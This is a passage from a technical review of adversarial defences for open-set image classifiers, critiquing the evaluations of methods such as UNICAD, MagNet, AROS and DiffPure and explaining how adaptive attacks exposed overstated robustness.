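The same re-test casts doubt on whether the extra parts help. When the attacker perturbed the unknown images at 8/255, the defence beat plain adversarial training by 0.046 using OpenMax, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. It was slightly behind with CIFAR-100 as the known classes (0.330 against 0.350), and also behind on CIFAR-10 when the maximum softmax probability replaced OpenMax (0.407 against 0.442). Any benefit from the richer features seems to depend on the dataset and on the rule applied to them.

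### FGSM results that are too good

A separate problem with the FGSM results is that, on TinyImageNet, the 2022 network classified 81.2% of perturbed known images correctly, while the undefended network classified only 56.8% of clean ones correctly. Shao and colleagues explain that the training set is small, with 500 images in each of 20 classes, so perturbed images add useful variety and reduce overfitting. This may partly explain the gap, but it can't explain the black-box results.

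On CIFAR-10, the 2022 network's accuracy was 93.4% under white-box FGSM but 83.0% under FGSM perturbations computed on a substitute model. An attacker with full access could also use the substitute's perturbations, so if the budgets were the same, as they appear to have been, the network's accuracy against a competent white-box attacker can't be much above 83%. The network's gradients must have been a poor guide for the one-step attack.

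A likely cause is that the attacker computes an FGSM perturbation from the correct label. The budget was 0.3, or about 77 levels out of 255, so the perturbation is strong and visible. A network that trains on thousands of these perturbations may learn to predict the label from the perturbation itself. Perturbations from another network would not reveal the label in the same way.

White-box PGD did more damage to the 2022 network than black-box PGD on both SVHN and CIFAR-10, as expected, so this anomaly did not occur with PGD. The PGD columns are therefore the better evidence of how well the network resists attacks on the label, and they show smaller gains.

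### The unknown "2" that came back as a "9"

The decoder shows what the features retain. When Shao and colleagues used it to rebuild perturbed house numbers from their features, known digits came out clean and recognisable, while unknown ones were blurred and distorted. In the 2020 paper, an unknown "2" came out looking like a "9", and in the 2022 paper, an unknown "2" came out as something between a "3" and an "8".

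*Supplementary Material for Open-set Adversarial Defense*, by Shao, Perera and colleagues, lists the classes in each split. Only the second SVHN split has "9" as a known digit and "2" as an unknown one. The digits "3" and "8" are also known in that split. If the pictures come from it, the network rebuilt an unknown digit out of the digits it had trained on.

Shao and colleagues regard the poor reconstructions as a good sign. They argue that the decoder fails on unknown digits because their features lie far from those of known digits. Two-dimensional plots of the features also show less overlap than for the other methods. Their argument is plausible for blurred images, but a "2" reconstructed as a convincing "9" suggests that its features are close to those of a real "9", in which case OpenMax would be unlikely to reject it.

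One image from each paper can't show how often this happens, but the training does create the risk. The network is trained to remove noise using only known classes, so it learns to map any input to something that could have come from those classes. This removes the noise from a perturbed "9", but it may also remove the evidence that a "2" is unknown.

### Later networks tested on withheld classes

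Two later defences were tested against attacks on the rejection score in a setting close to Shao and colleagues', with 60% of a dataset's classes treated as known and the rest as unknown. Neither test included the Open-Set Defense Network for comparison.

*RODEO* introduced a defence of the same name that generates outliers close to the known classes. It looks up words related to each known label, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds damaged versions such as "broken screw". An image generator then starts from a noisy photograph of a screw and changes it towards the new description. The classifier trains on perturbed versions of both the real and the generated images, treating the generated ones as a reject class.

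A simple model explains why close outliers help. Suppose known inputs cluster around 0 and unknown ones around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move any input by 0.5. If the training outliers also cluster around 4, the best border is at 2, and the attacker can get about 7% of unknown inputs accepted as known. If the training outliers cluster around 6 instead, the border moves to 3 and the share rises to 31%.

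AROS, the defence in the 2024 paper on Lyapunov-stabilized embeddings, adversarially trains a classifier on the known classes and fits a Gaussian distribution to its features. It then samples improbable features from that distribution to stand in for unknown classes, so it needs no outlier images. The features pass through a dynamical system, $dz/dt=h(z)$, and training encourages them to settle at stable resting points. With $h(z)=-(z-3)$, for example, a feature that an attacker has moved from 3 to 3.4 drifts back to 3. A final layer pushes the resting points of known and unknown features apart.

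Stability in AROS requires the diagonal entries of the derivative of $h$ to be negative, but a term in the paper's printed loss rewards positive ones. Anyone implementing AROS from the paper should check the sign of that term.

The table shows the AUROC before and after a 1,000-step PGD attack on the rejection score. The attack has a budget of 8/255 and perturbs images from both known and unknown classes.

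| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.652 → 0.206 | 0.617 → 0.179 |
| ALOE | 0.524 → 0.256 | 0.498 → 0.182 |
| ATD | 0.490 → 0.324 | 0.505 → 0.361 |
| RODEO | 0.796 → 0.627 | 0.641 → 0.353 |
| AROS | 0.788 → 0.695 | 0.670 → 0.582 |

Adversarial training had an AUROC of 0.688 on CIFAR-10 under PGD in Shao and colleagues' test, but 0.206 here. The networks, scoring rules and splits differ, but the gap is so large that the change of target is probably the main reason. ALOE and ATD were close to chance even before the attack, so the outliers they trained on did little to help them detect withheld classes of the same dataset.

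RODEO's result on CIFAR-10 may be too favourable to show how well the method detects classes that nobody anticipated. If "dog" is known and "cat" is withheld, "cat" is an obvious related word, so the generator can supply pictures of a class that the test treats as unknown. The filters that RODEO describes remove images too close to the known classes, but not images of withheld classes.

AROS avoids that problem, and its results are the best evidence so far that robust features can retain information about unknown classes. The results need careful checking because a system that pulls perturbed features back to a resting point can also shrink the gradients that PGD relies on. When CIFAR-100 supplied the unknown classes, AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, reduced AUROC to 0.789, only slightly below the 0.801 under PGD. Shrunken gradients are therefore a less likely explanation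 for the robustness, but an attack built to push features from one resting point to the other would be a harder test.

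## How does detect-and-purify tell an attacked input from an unknown class, and how well did it test?

An image's features can look abnormal because the image shows an unknown class or because it shows a known class with adversarial noise added. A system that only measures how abnormal the features are can't distinguish the two cases. Detect-and-purify systems try to do so by removing the noise and checking the image again. If cats are a known class and foxes are not, the system should then recognize an attacked image of a cat but still reject an image of a fox. Bendale and Boult did this by hand when they blurred a rejected photograph of a hammerhead shark.

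*UNICAD* (Lopez Pellicer, Giatgong and colleagues, 2024) built the idea into a complete system by combining a new denoiser with two earlier methods from the same Lancaster University group: Sim-DNN, which detects attacks, and xClass, which detects new classes. Both methods look for a drop in similarity to stored examples, so neither can tell an attack from a new class.

### How UNICAD flags an input

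UNICAD uses a trained network to turn each image into a feature vector. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues tried two networks, the older VGG-16 (4,096 numbers per image) and the newer DINOv2 (1,536 numbers). For each known class, the system stores several typical training images as prototypes, chosen where the class's feature vectors are most densely packed. On CIFAR-10, it stored about 0.17% of the 50,000 training images, or about 85.

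The similarity between an image with features $x$ and a prototype $\pi$ is

$$S(x,\pi)=\frac{1}{1+\|x-\pi\|^2/s^2}$$

where $s$ is the spread of the images around that prototype. Similarity is 1 at the prototype, 0.80 at a distance of half the spread and 0.50 at a distance equal to the spread.

Soares, Angelov and Suri introduced Sim-DNN in *Similarity-based Deep Neural Network to Detect Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks*, where they divide this number by the sum of the similarities to all the prototypes. If UNICAD does the same, its score shares a weakness with softmax. With two prototypes, an image with similarities of 0.80 and 0.20 scores 0.80, and so does a much stranger image with similarities of 0.20 and 0.05. The examples below leave out the division.

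With $\lambda(x)$ for the similarity to the nearest prototype, UNICAD flags an image if

$$\lambda(x)<\mu-m\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the similarity scores so far, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $m$ sets how large a drop the system tolerates. UNICAD's formula for the running mean is misprinted. Soares and colleagues give it correctly:

$$\mu_i=\frac{i-1}{i}\,\mu_{i-1}+\frac1i\,\lambda_i$$

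Lopez Pellicer and colleagues don't state their value of $m$. Angelov and Soares, in *Detecting and Learning from Unknown by Extremely Weak Supervision*, used 3 for xClass. At that setting, no more than 10% of the scores used to calculate the mean and standard deviation can fall below the threshold, whatever their distribution, and only about 0.1% do if they follow a bell curve. This limits false alarms on known images, but not how many unknown images go undetected.

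A running mean can also drift. Suppose 1,000 images have a mean score of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which puts the threshold at 0.65. If 100 strange images with scores of 0.30 then arrive and the system updates both statistics, the mean falls to 0.75, the standard deviation triples to 0.15 and the threshold drops to 0.30. An attacker could deliberately lower the threshold this way before sending the image they want accepted. An operator can prevent this by fixing the mean and standard deviation after training.

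### The denoiser

UNICAD sends flagged images to a denoising autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues trained it on clean images and on images perturbed with FGSM at budgets of 0.03 and 0.3. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal L(x,x')=\omega_1\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{MSE}}+\omega_2\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SSIM}}+\omega_3\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{feat}}$$

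where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the rebuilt one and the weights $\omega$ set the balance.

The first part of the loss is the mean squared difference between pixel values. On its own, it is a poor measure of adversarial noise, which is small by design. If the autoencoder left a perturbation of 0.03 on every pixel, this part would be only 0.0009.

The second part compares the structure of the two images:

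$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SSIM}}=1-\frac{2ab+C_1}{a^2+b^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2c+C_2}{v+w+C_2}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the average pixel values of the original and the rebuilt image, $v$ and $w$ are their variances, $c$ is the covariance between them, and the small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The loss is higher when the rebuilt image is too dark, too low in contrast or blurred.

The third part compares feature vectors from the same network that UNICAD uses for classification. With $\phi$ for that network,

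$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{feat}}=1-\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)$$

The feature loss directly targets the damage that the noise does to the features. But it compares only the directions of the two feature vectors, while UNICAD's similarity also depends on their lengths. If a rebuilt image's feature vector points the right way but is half as long as it should be, the feature loss is zero, yet the vector may lie far from every prototype.

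As printed, the second term of the paper's overall training objective compares the rebuilt image with the attacked one. Implementing it that way would reward the autoencoder for keeping the noise. The surrounding text makes clear that the rebuilt image should be compared with the clean one.

### The second check

UNICAD computes the rebuilt image's similarity to the prototypes and applies the same threshold again. If the similarity now meets the threshold, the system assigns the image to the matching class and records the original as an attack. If the similarity is still too low, the system assigns the image to a new class and stores it as that class's first prototype.

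UNICAD can create a class from one image, so an attacked image of a cat that the denoiser fails to repair may become a permanent prototype, and later images with similar noise may match it. Angelov and Soares were more cautious with xClass. Because a single outlier could be an accident, xClass sets an unfamiliar image aside and forms a class only when several similar ones have accumulated.

The second check also depends on the denoiser not changing images from unknown classes. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues expect it to return such images unedited, but it learns to rebuild only images from known classes. The decoder in Shao and colleagues' network was trained in a similar way, and it rebuilt an unknown "2" as something like a "9". If UNICAD's denoiser made a truck look more like a car, the system would report the truck as an attacked car.

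### Four inputs

In an invented example, the mean is 0.80, the standard deviation is 0.05 and $m$ is 3, so the threshold is 0.65. Cats are a known class and foxes are not.

| Input | Similarity | Flagged? | Similarity after denoising | UNICAD's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 0.78 | No | – | Cat |
| Cat with adversarial noise | 0.40 | Yes | 0.76 | Cat, under attack |
| Clean fox | 0.45 | Yes | 0.47 | New class |
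| Fox perturbed to look like a cat | 0.75 | No | – | Cat |

The last row is an inference from UNICAD's design, because Lopez Pellicer and colleagues report no test of this case. The perturbed fox scores above 0.65, so the system never flags it and the denoiser never removes the noise.

UNICAD's second check can accept an image that the first one flagged, but it can't reject an image that the first one accepted. Adding the purifier can therefore only increase the number of unknown inputs that the system accepts. Even with a better denoiser, UNICAD would be at best as secure against false familiarity attacks as its first threshold alone. The purifier protects known inputs whose similarity has dropped, as in a false novelty attack.

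Attacks on images from known classes can also avoid the purifier. UNICAD assumes that an attack lowers an image's similarity to the class prototypes, as attacks that only try to change the label often do. LOTS instead moved an image's activations towards the stored mean of another class. If an attacker used this method to move a cat's features to the dog prototype, the similarity would be high, and the system would classify the image as a dog without purifying it.

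The attacker has to move the fox's features by at least 0.53 times the spread, because a similarity of 0.45 corresponds to a distance of 1.11 times the spread and 0.75 to a distance of 0.58. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) explains how such a distance relates to the pixels. If a network never stretches the distance between two images by more than a factor $L$, then moving the features by $D$ takes a pixel change of at least $D/L$. An ordinary deep network has no useful limit of this kind, so a tiny change to the image can move the features a long way.

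Khan and colleagues trained networks to limit how much they stretch distances between images, then classified each image by its nearest prototype. On handwritten digits, these networks kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.20, while the accuracy of networks trained without the constraint collapsed. They did not test UNICAD or unknown classes, but the result suggests that the feature extractor matters more than the purifier for stopping perturbed images, and UNICAD uses ordinary feature extractors.

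### Results on CIFAR-10

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues tested the denoiser alone, applied to every image before an ordinary classifier, and then tested the complete system. The table gives the percentage of images each version labelled correctly. The last row gives the percentage of unseen-class images that UNICAD identified as new.

| Test | DINOv2, undefended | DINOv2, denoiser only | DINOv2, UNICAD | VGG-16, undefended | VGG-16, denoiser only | VGG-16, UNICAD |
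|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.63 | 97.24 | 92.93 | 92.0 | 93.10 | 80.86 |
| FGSM, 0.01 | 58.9 | 90.3 | 77.37 | 31.06 | 82.67 | 70.01 |
| FGSM, 0.03 | 17.3 | 88.87 | 76.02 | 22.56 | 78.10 | 64.9 |
| FGSM, 0.3 | 12.4 | 92.24 | 81.10 | 0.11 | 83.26 | 73.09 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 56.8 | 90.55 | 77.77 | 0.05 | 83.58 | 74.81 |
| PGD, 0.3 | 0.7 | 92.71 | 82.29 | 32.12 | 85.82 | 72.63 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.8 | 93.7 | 79.33 | 0.00 | 83.2 | 73.2 |
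| Unseen class | – | – | 83.38 | – | – | 62.30 |

With DINOv2, UNICAD labelled between 76% and 82% of attacked images correctly, while the undefended network sometimes got fewer than 1% right. It also rejected most images of the unseen class, which the denoiser can't do alone. These are good results for a single system, if the attacks were well designed.

On known classes, however, the denoiser alone did better in every test. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues say UNICAD is less accurate because it also detects unseen classes and classifies by prototype. With VGG-16, the prototypes probably account for most of the loss, because UNICAD trailed the denoiser by about as much on clean images (12 points) as under attack (9 to 13). With DINOv2, the gap was 4 points on clean images but 10 to 14 under attack, so something else must have gone wrong with the attacked images. For example, the first check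 may have missed some attacks, or the second may have rejected some repaired images.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues chose to purify only flagged images because purifying everything adds computation and often lowers clean accuracy. *DDSA*, an earlier denoiser they compare with theirs, cleans every input, and its accuracy on clean images was only 81.4%. But their own denoiser lowered DINOv2's clean accuracy by less than half a point. An engineer could therefore put it in front of the prototypes and clean every image, which would at least give the system a chance to remove the noise from a perturbed fox. They did not report testing this arrangement, and they acknowledge as a limitation that they left out ablations for lack of space.

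### What do the percentages count?

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues measured UNICAD's accuracy on clean images at the first decision, and on attacked and unseen images at the final decision, after denoising. But in UNICAD's design, an attacked image that gets past the first decision never reaches the final one. They don't say whether they counted such images as errors, left them out or sent every attacked image to the denoiser. If they left them out or denoised everything, the results overstate the whole system's accuracy.

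UNICAD's reported results omit the share of attacks that the first check flagged. The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate for the strongest noise, if they cover every attacked image. Undefended DINOv2 labelled only 0.7% of images correctly under PGD at 0.3, so nearly all of UNICAD's 82.29% must have come from images that it flagged and repaired. At 0.01, undefended DINOv2 labelled 56.8% correctly, so many of UNICAD's correct answers could have come from attacks that it missed but that didn't cause a wrong label.

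Results for Sim-DNN suggest that a detector of this kind misses many attacks. Soares and colleagues reported detection rates between 66.1% and 81.1% on selected ImageNet images, with 89.9% on clean ones. A later paper from the same group, *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Li, Angelov and Suri, 2024), tested Sim-DNN on CIFAR-10 and reported 65.7% on attacked images, averaged over seven attacks, and 82.0% on clean ones. At the CIFAR-10 rate, roughly a third of attacked images would never reach a purifier.

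Soares and colleagues also found that stronger noise is easier to detect because it lowers similarity further. This may be one reason UNICAD did better at a budget of 0.3 than at 0.01 in three of the four comparisons (the exception was VGG-16 under PGD). It can't be the only reason, because the denoiser did better at 0.3 in all four even without a detector.

### One unseen class

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues tested the detection of new classes by training UNICAD on nine CIFAR-10 classes, withholding trucks, and then showing it all 6,000 truck images without any attack. It recognised 83.38% as new with DINOv2 and 62.30% with VGG-16, so it mistook about 1,000 trucks for a known class with DINOv2 and about 2,260 with VGG-16.

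Trucks are a hard choice of unknown class, as they point out, because cars were a known class. Other classes might well give better results. Angelov and Soares reported 99.12% accuracy for xClass on road scenes with rainy days as the new class, which suggests how much the result depends on the choice. The standard test therefore averages results over five different splits.

The detection formula counts correct decisions on both known and unknown images, but this test contained only trucks, the unknown class, so a system that labelled every image as new would score 100%. UNICAD probably didn't do this, given its accuracy on clean images, although that accuracy comes from a separate system trained on all ten classes. The trucks were also not entirely new to the system, because VGG-16 had already trained on ImageNet, which includes fire engines, tow trucks and other kinds of truck, and DINOv2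 had trained on a very large set of images.

With VGG-16, UNICAD's 62.30% is identical to the result for xClass, which has no purifier. An exact tie is odd, though Lopez Pellicer and colleagues present it as matching xClass. UNICAD counts a truck as new only if it fails both checks. If the first check was the same as in xClass, the denoiser can't have made any of the about 3,740 flagged trucks look familiar. Some of those trucks were presumably so close to the threshold that a slight change would have been enough. The denoiser may have reproduced the images exceptionally accurately, or the figure may come from the first check alone.

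More importantly, there is no result for attacked trucks. All the attacks in the table start from known classes, and success means recovering the correct label. The experiments therefore test UNICAD on attacks and on unknown classes separately, but not on attacked images from an unknown class.

### Were the attacks strong enough?

The paper names the attacks and their budgets but does not state which parts of UNICAD the attacker used to compute the gradients. An attack through the whole pipeline would have to account for the similarity scores, the threshold and the denoiser, all of which an attack on the feature network's ordinary classifier would ignore. Because there is no evidence that anyone tried an adaptive attack, the reported results can't establish that UNICAD withstands one.

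PGD at 0.01 reduced VGG-16 to 0.05% accuracy, but xClass, which uses VGG-16's features, kept 49.3%. This would make sense if the attacker targeted VGG-16's own class scores and then showed the same images to xClass. But the Carlini-Wagner attack left xClass with 0.6%, so the evidence for this is mixed.

The undefended baselines also raise doubts about how well the attacks worked. Under PGD, VGG-16's accuracy rose from 0.05% at a budget of 0.01 to 32.12% at 0.3. A larger budget can't make an attacker's task harder, because it allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Single-step FGSM at 0.3 reduced VGG-16's accuracy to 0.11%, far lower than PGD did with the same budget. PGD must have been poorly optimized at that setting, perhaps because its steps were too large. UNICAD's 72.63% in the same row is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since the attack was also much less effective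 than it should have been against the undefended network.

The denoiser results probably also contain a copying error. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list a version of the denoiser that used VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, for the feature loss. Its results match those of the VGG-16 version to two decimal places in six of the seven tests, which would hardly ever happen with two separately trained denoisers tested on 10,000 images.

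The denoiser was trained on FGSM at strengths of 0.03 and 0.3, which are also two of the three strengths in the FGSM tests. This overlap did not obviously inflate the results, since UNICAD did worst at 0.03 with both networks and did about as well against PGD and Carlini-Wagner, which were not used in training. The denoiser seems to generalise to other ways of computing noise, at least when the attacker does not take the denoiser into account.

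### Follow-ups

Li and colleagues, three of whom also worked on UNICAD, cite it as an example of prototype-based detection and criticise that approach because a prototype for a whole category can miss differences between individual objects. For example, a system trained on some types of tank may struggle with a new one. Their alternative learns to separate individual images as well as categories. On CIFAR-10, its largest version scored 94.8% on clean images and 89.0% on attacked ones, far above Sim-DNN. But it only detects attacks, and they did not include UNICAD in the comparison.

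Alvaro Lopez Pellicer's poster on *UNICAD* proposes further work on closely related classes such as trucks and cars, a better denoiser, and tests on more realistic data such as LARD, a runway-detection image dataset. Lancaster University's list of Lopez Pellicer's publications includes papers on deepfakes and runway detection but no extension of UNICAD. No independent group appears to have published a test of UNICAD, so the CIFAR-10 results above remain the only direct evidence of how well it works.

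## Would detect-and-purify hold against an attacker who knows it is there?

Nobody appears to have tried an adaptive attack on UNICAD. But such an attack broke an earlier defence with the same two parts, a detector and a purifier, within six months of its release.

### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, protected an existing classifier with detectors and a "reformer", their name for a purifier. Both are autoencoders trained to copy clean images. An autoencoder $A$ that has seen only handwritten digits copies digits well and most other things badly, so one kind of detector measures the copying error

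$$E(x)=\|x-A(x)\|_p$$

and rejects the image if the error is above a threshold. Another kind compares the classifier's probabilities for the image with those for its copy, because copying tends to change them more when the image carries an attack. Any image that passes every detector goes through the reformer and then to the classifier. UNICAD purifies the images that its detector flags, whereas MagNet rejects those and purifies all the others.

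Meng and Chen also considered unfamiliar inputs, adding a detector partly because a digit classifier cannot reject an image with no digit in it. However, they tested their defence on perturbed images of known classes and, as in most tests of reject classes, counted a rejected attack as correct.

MagNet correctly labelled or rejected more than 99% of attacked digits under nine of ten attacks when the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. Meng and Chen then ran the Carlini-Wagner attack through the reformer, and every attempt fooled MagNet. They concluded that defending against an attacker with full knowledge was not yet possible. Instead, they trained several different autoencoders and picked one at random for each use. This raised accuracy from 0% to 80% against an attacker who knew everything except the autoencoders' parameters.

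Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, defeated the randomised version too. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own to stand in for the defender's 16, and looked for an image $x'$ that minimised

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_j \ell_j(x')+d\sum_j\max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. Each $\ell_j$ falls as the classifier's output on the image cleaned by reformer $j$ moves towards the attacker's chosen class. The last sum reaches zero when every detector score $D_j$ is below its threshold $\tau_j$. Carlini and Wagner set the thresholds on their own detectors to flag 1% of clean images, while the defender's flagged only 0.1%. An image that passed their detectors therefore usually scored well below the defender's thresholds.

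The attack on MagNet reached its chosen class for 99% of digits and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The defence raised the average perturbation, measured as Euclidean distance, from 1.64 to 2.25 on digits and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10, but the attacked CIFAR-10 images still looked normal.

The same paper includes an attack on APE-GAN, a purifier trained to turn attacked images back into clean ones. The attacked images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and purification increased that distance to 5.8. The purifier made the perturbations larger because it is also a neural network and the attack had fooled it.

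### Attacks that ignored part of the defence

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded ten detection methods proposed over the previous year. One of them, by Grosse and colleagues, trained a digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. The classifier detected 98.5% of attacks computed on the undefended network. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the network with the extra class, it succeeded every time, and the average perturbation grew only from 2.05 to 2.26.

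The most common fault in the original tests was that the researchers attacked the classifier alone and then checked whether the detector flagged the resulting inputs. Six of the ten methods did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was there.

A less obvious fault is to include the detector in the attack but combine the two parts badly. If one part of the loss is thousands of times larger than the other, gradient descent will neglect the smaller one and the defence will look strong. For a detector with logit $Z_D$, positive when it raises an alarm, Carlini and Wagner gave the classifier an artificial extra logit

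$$(Z_D+1)\cdot\max_k Z_k$$

where $Z_k$ are the classifier's own logits. Suppose the largest of these is 8, for "dog". If $Z_D$ is 0.5, the extra logit is 12 and the alarm wins. If the attacker lowers $Z_D$ to −0.5, the extra logit drops to 4 and "dog" wins. All the numbers have a similar scale, so an ordinary attack on a classifier can handle the combination.

Researchers responded to such failures by running adaptive tests. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no new defences had such a test in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. These tests were not enough, as Tramèr and colleagues showed by circumventing thirteen defences. In seven cases, one lesson was to attack the full defence, or something close to it. In five, the original loss was a poor measure of success, so even a perfect optimiser could have minimised it without fooling the system. Attacks that end in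 a reject class have the same fault. Against detectors, Tramèr and colleagues often took a natural image of another class and copied its internal features, as LOTS does. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones that had failed.

Attackers have two standard tools for purifiers whose gradients are hard to use. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient through a simpler substitute, often by assuming that the purifier returns its input unchanged. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many runs of a purifier that behaves randomly.

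### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage of detecting attacked images over labelling them correctly is at most a factor of two in the size of the perturbation. Researchers had turned to detection partly because it seemed easier.

Take a detector that is robust at distance $\varepsilon$. It labels a clean cat correctly, and for every perturbation of that cat up to $\varepsilon$ it either says "cat" or raises an alarm. From this detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never raises an alarm and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$:

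1. Run the detector on the attacked image. If there is no alarm, use its label.
2. If there is an alarm, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of the attacked one for an image that causes no alarm, and use the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original cat image is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the attacked image and the detector doesn't flag it. The search may find a different unflagged image first, but that image is at most $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ from the original, and the only label the detector is allowed to give within that distance is "cat".

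The theorem applies only to distance measures that obey the triangle inequality, which rules out the usual way of measuring stickers and patches. The search is also far too slow to run on a deep network, so the classifier exists only in principle. Tramèr further argues that a strong detector would be as surprising as a strong classifier. This assumes that unlimited computing time during classification would not by itself make classifiers much more robust. The evidence supports that assumption, since the classifier needs no more training data than the detector and data seem to be the main limit on robustness, but nobody has proved it.

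The result is most useful for checking whether a detector's claimed accuracy is plausible. A researcher can compare the accuracy claimed for a detector at $\varepsilon$ with the accuracy of the best robust classifier at $\varepsilon/2$. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. For one, the claimed accuracy was 75% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks. Passing the check is only weak evidence that a detector is robust. Roth and colleagues claimed 66% for their detector at a budget of 8/255, less than the 79% that the best classifier achieved at 4/255, yet the detector was among the thirteen defences broken in 2020.

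UNICAD's results count only correct labels, so the check applies without halving the attack budget, and the results fail it. With DINOv2, UNICAD labelled 82.29% of images correctly under PGD at a budget of 0.3, which is about 77/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison labelled 44% correctly at a much smaller budget, 13/255. A much stronger attack on UNICAD therefore almost certainly exists.

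The factor of two also does not apply to open-set recognition. Under Tramèr's definition, a detector can raise an alarm on a perturbed cat, but a system that resists false novelty attacks must classify it as a cat and still reject a perturbed fox. Together these requirements amount to robust classification with one extra class, at the full perturbation budget.

### Purification by diffusion

The purifiers in MagNet and UNICAD are small autoencoders, and a better generative model might remove noise more reliably. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time, and can create a new image by starting from pure noise. DiffPure instead adds some noise to the input image and starts from there.

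It begins by adding noise to the possibly attacked image $x_a$ in a single step:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise and $t^*$, between 0 and 1, sets how much noise is added. As $t^*$ grows, $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 and noise replaces the image. Suppose $\alpha(t^*)$ is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. The image then keeps 95% of its contrast, and each pixel gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. A perturbation of 8/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale is 0.06 here, so the standard deviation of the added noise is about five times the size of the perturbation.

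DiffPure then runs the generative model backwards from $t^*$ to 0 in many short steps of length $\Delta$:

$$x\leftarrow x+\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[x+2s_\theta(x,t)\big]\Delta+\sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta}\;z$$

The network $s_\theta$ estimates the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. $\beta(t)$ controls how fast the image changes, and $z$ is a small amount of fresh noise. The purified image goes to an ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining.

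Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer in KL divergence. They also derived a bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one, which grows with $t^*$. The noise must be strong enough to remove the attack without destroying the object. *DiffAttack* (2023) confirmed this trade-off on CIFAR-10, where more noise lowered clean accuracy, less noise made it easier for the attacker to compute gradients, and a moderate amount gave the best accuracy under attack.

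### How the early figures came to be too high

An attacker who wants the true gradient has to trace it through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which needs little memory but recovers only an approximate gradient by solving a second equation. Later researchers repeated the test with more accurate gradients. The figures below show DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images when the attacker can change each pixel value by only a limited amount. The studies differ in details such as the sampler, so small gaps between their results mean little.

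| Source | Gradient or attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| *Robust Evaluation*, 2023 | BPDA, with an approximate gradient | 81.45% |
| *Robust Evaluation*, 2023 | Full-gradient attack | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | PGD with full gradients and many noise draws | 45.83% |

The original figure comes from *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the two 2023 figures from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), and the last from *ADBM* (2024), which also proposes its own purifier. Between the second row and the third, DiffPure stayed the same but the attacker's gradient improved, and accuracy fell by 35 points.

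*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA did badly here. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change an image, so BPDA gets a good gradient by assuming that they change nothing. That assumption fails for a diffusion purifier, which makes large, structured changes even to a clean image. An evaluation that uses only BPDA can therefore make a diffusion purifier look much safer than a blur when the difference comes from the attack rather than the defences.

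Randomness also inflates the figures. DiffPure draws new noise each time, so the same attacked image may fail once and then succeed. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that testing each image once understates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit it. Suppose an attacked image fools the classifier in 15% of purifications. The defence will usually pass a single test, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has about an 80% chance of getting through at least once.

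*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) separates the two possible sources of protection by giving the attacker the random draws in advance. Diffusion purifiers then could not remove adversarial perturbations. Their apparent robustness came mostly from the attacker not knowing what noise to expect. A real attacker seldom knows the draws, so this test gives a lower bound on security, but it undermines the idea that the generative model removes the attack.

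### The strongest re-tests

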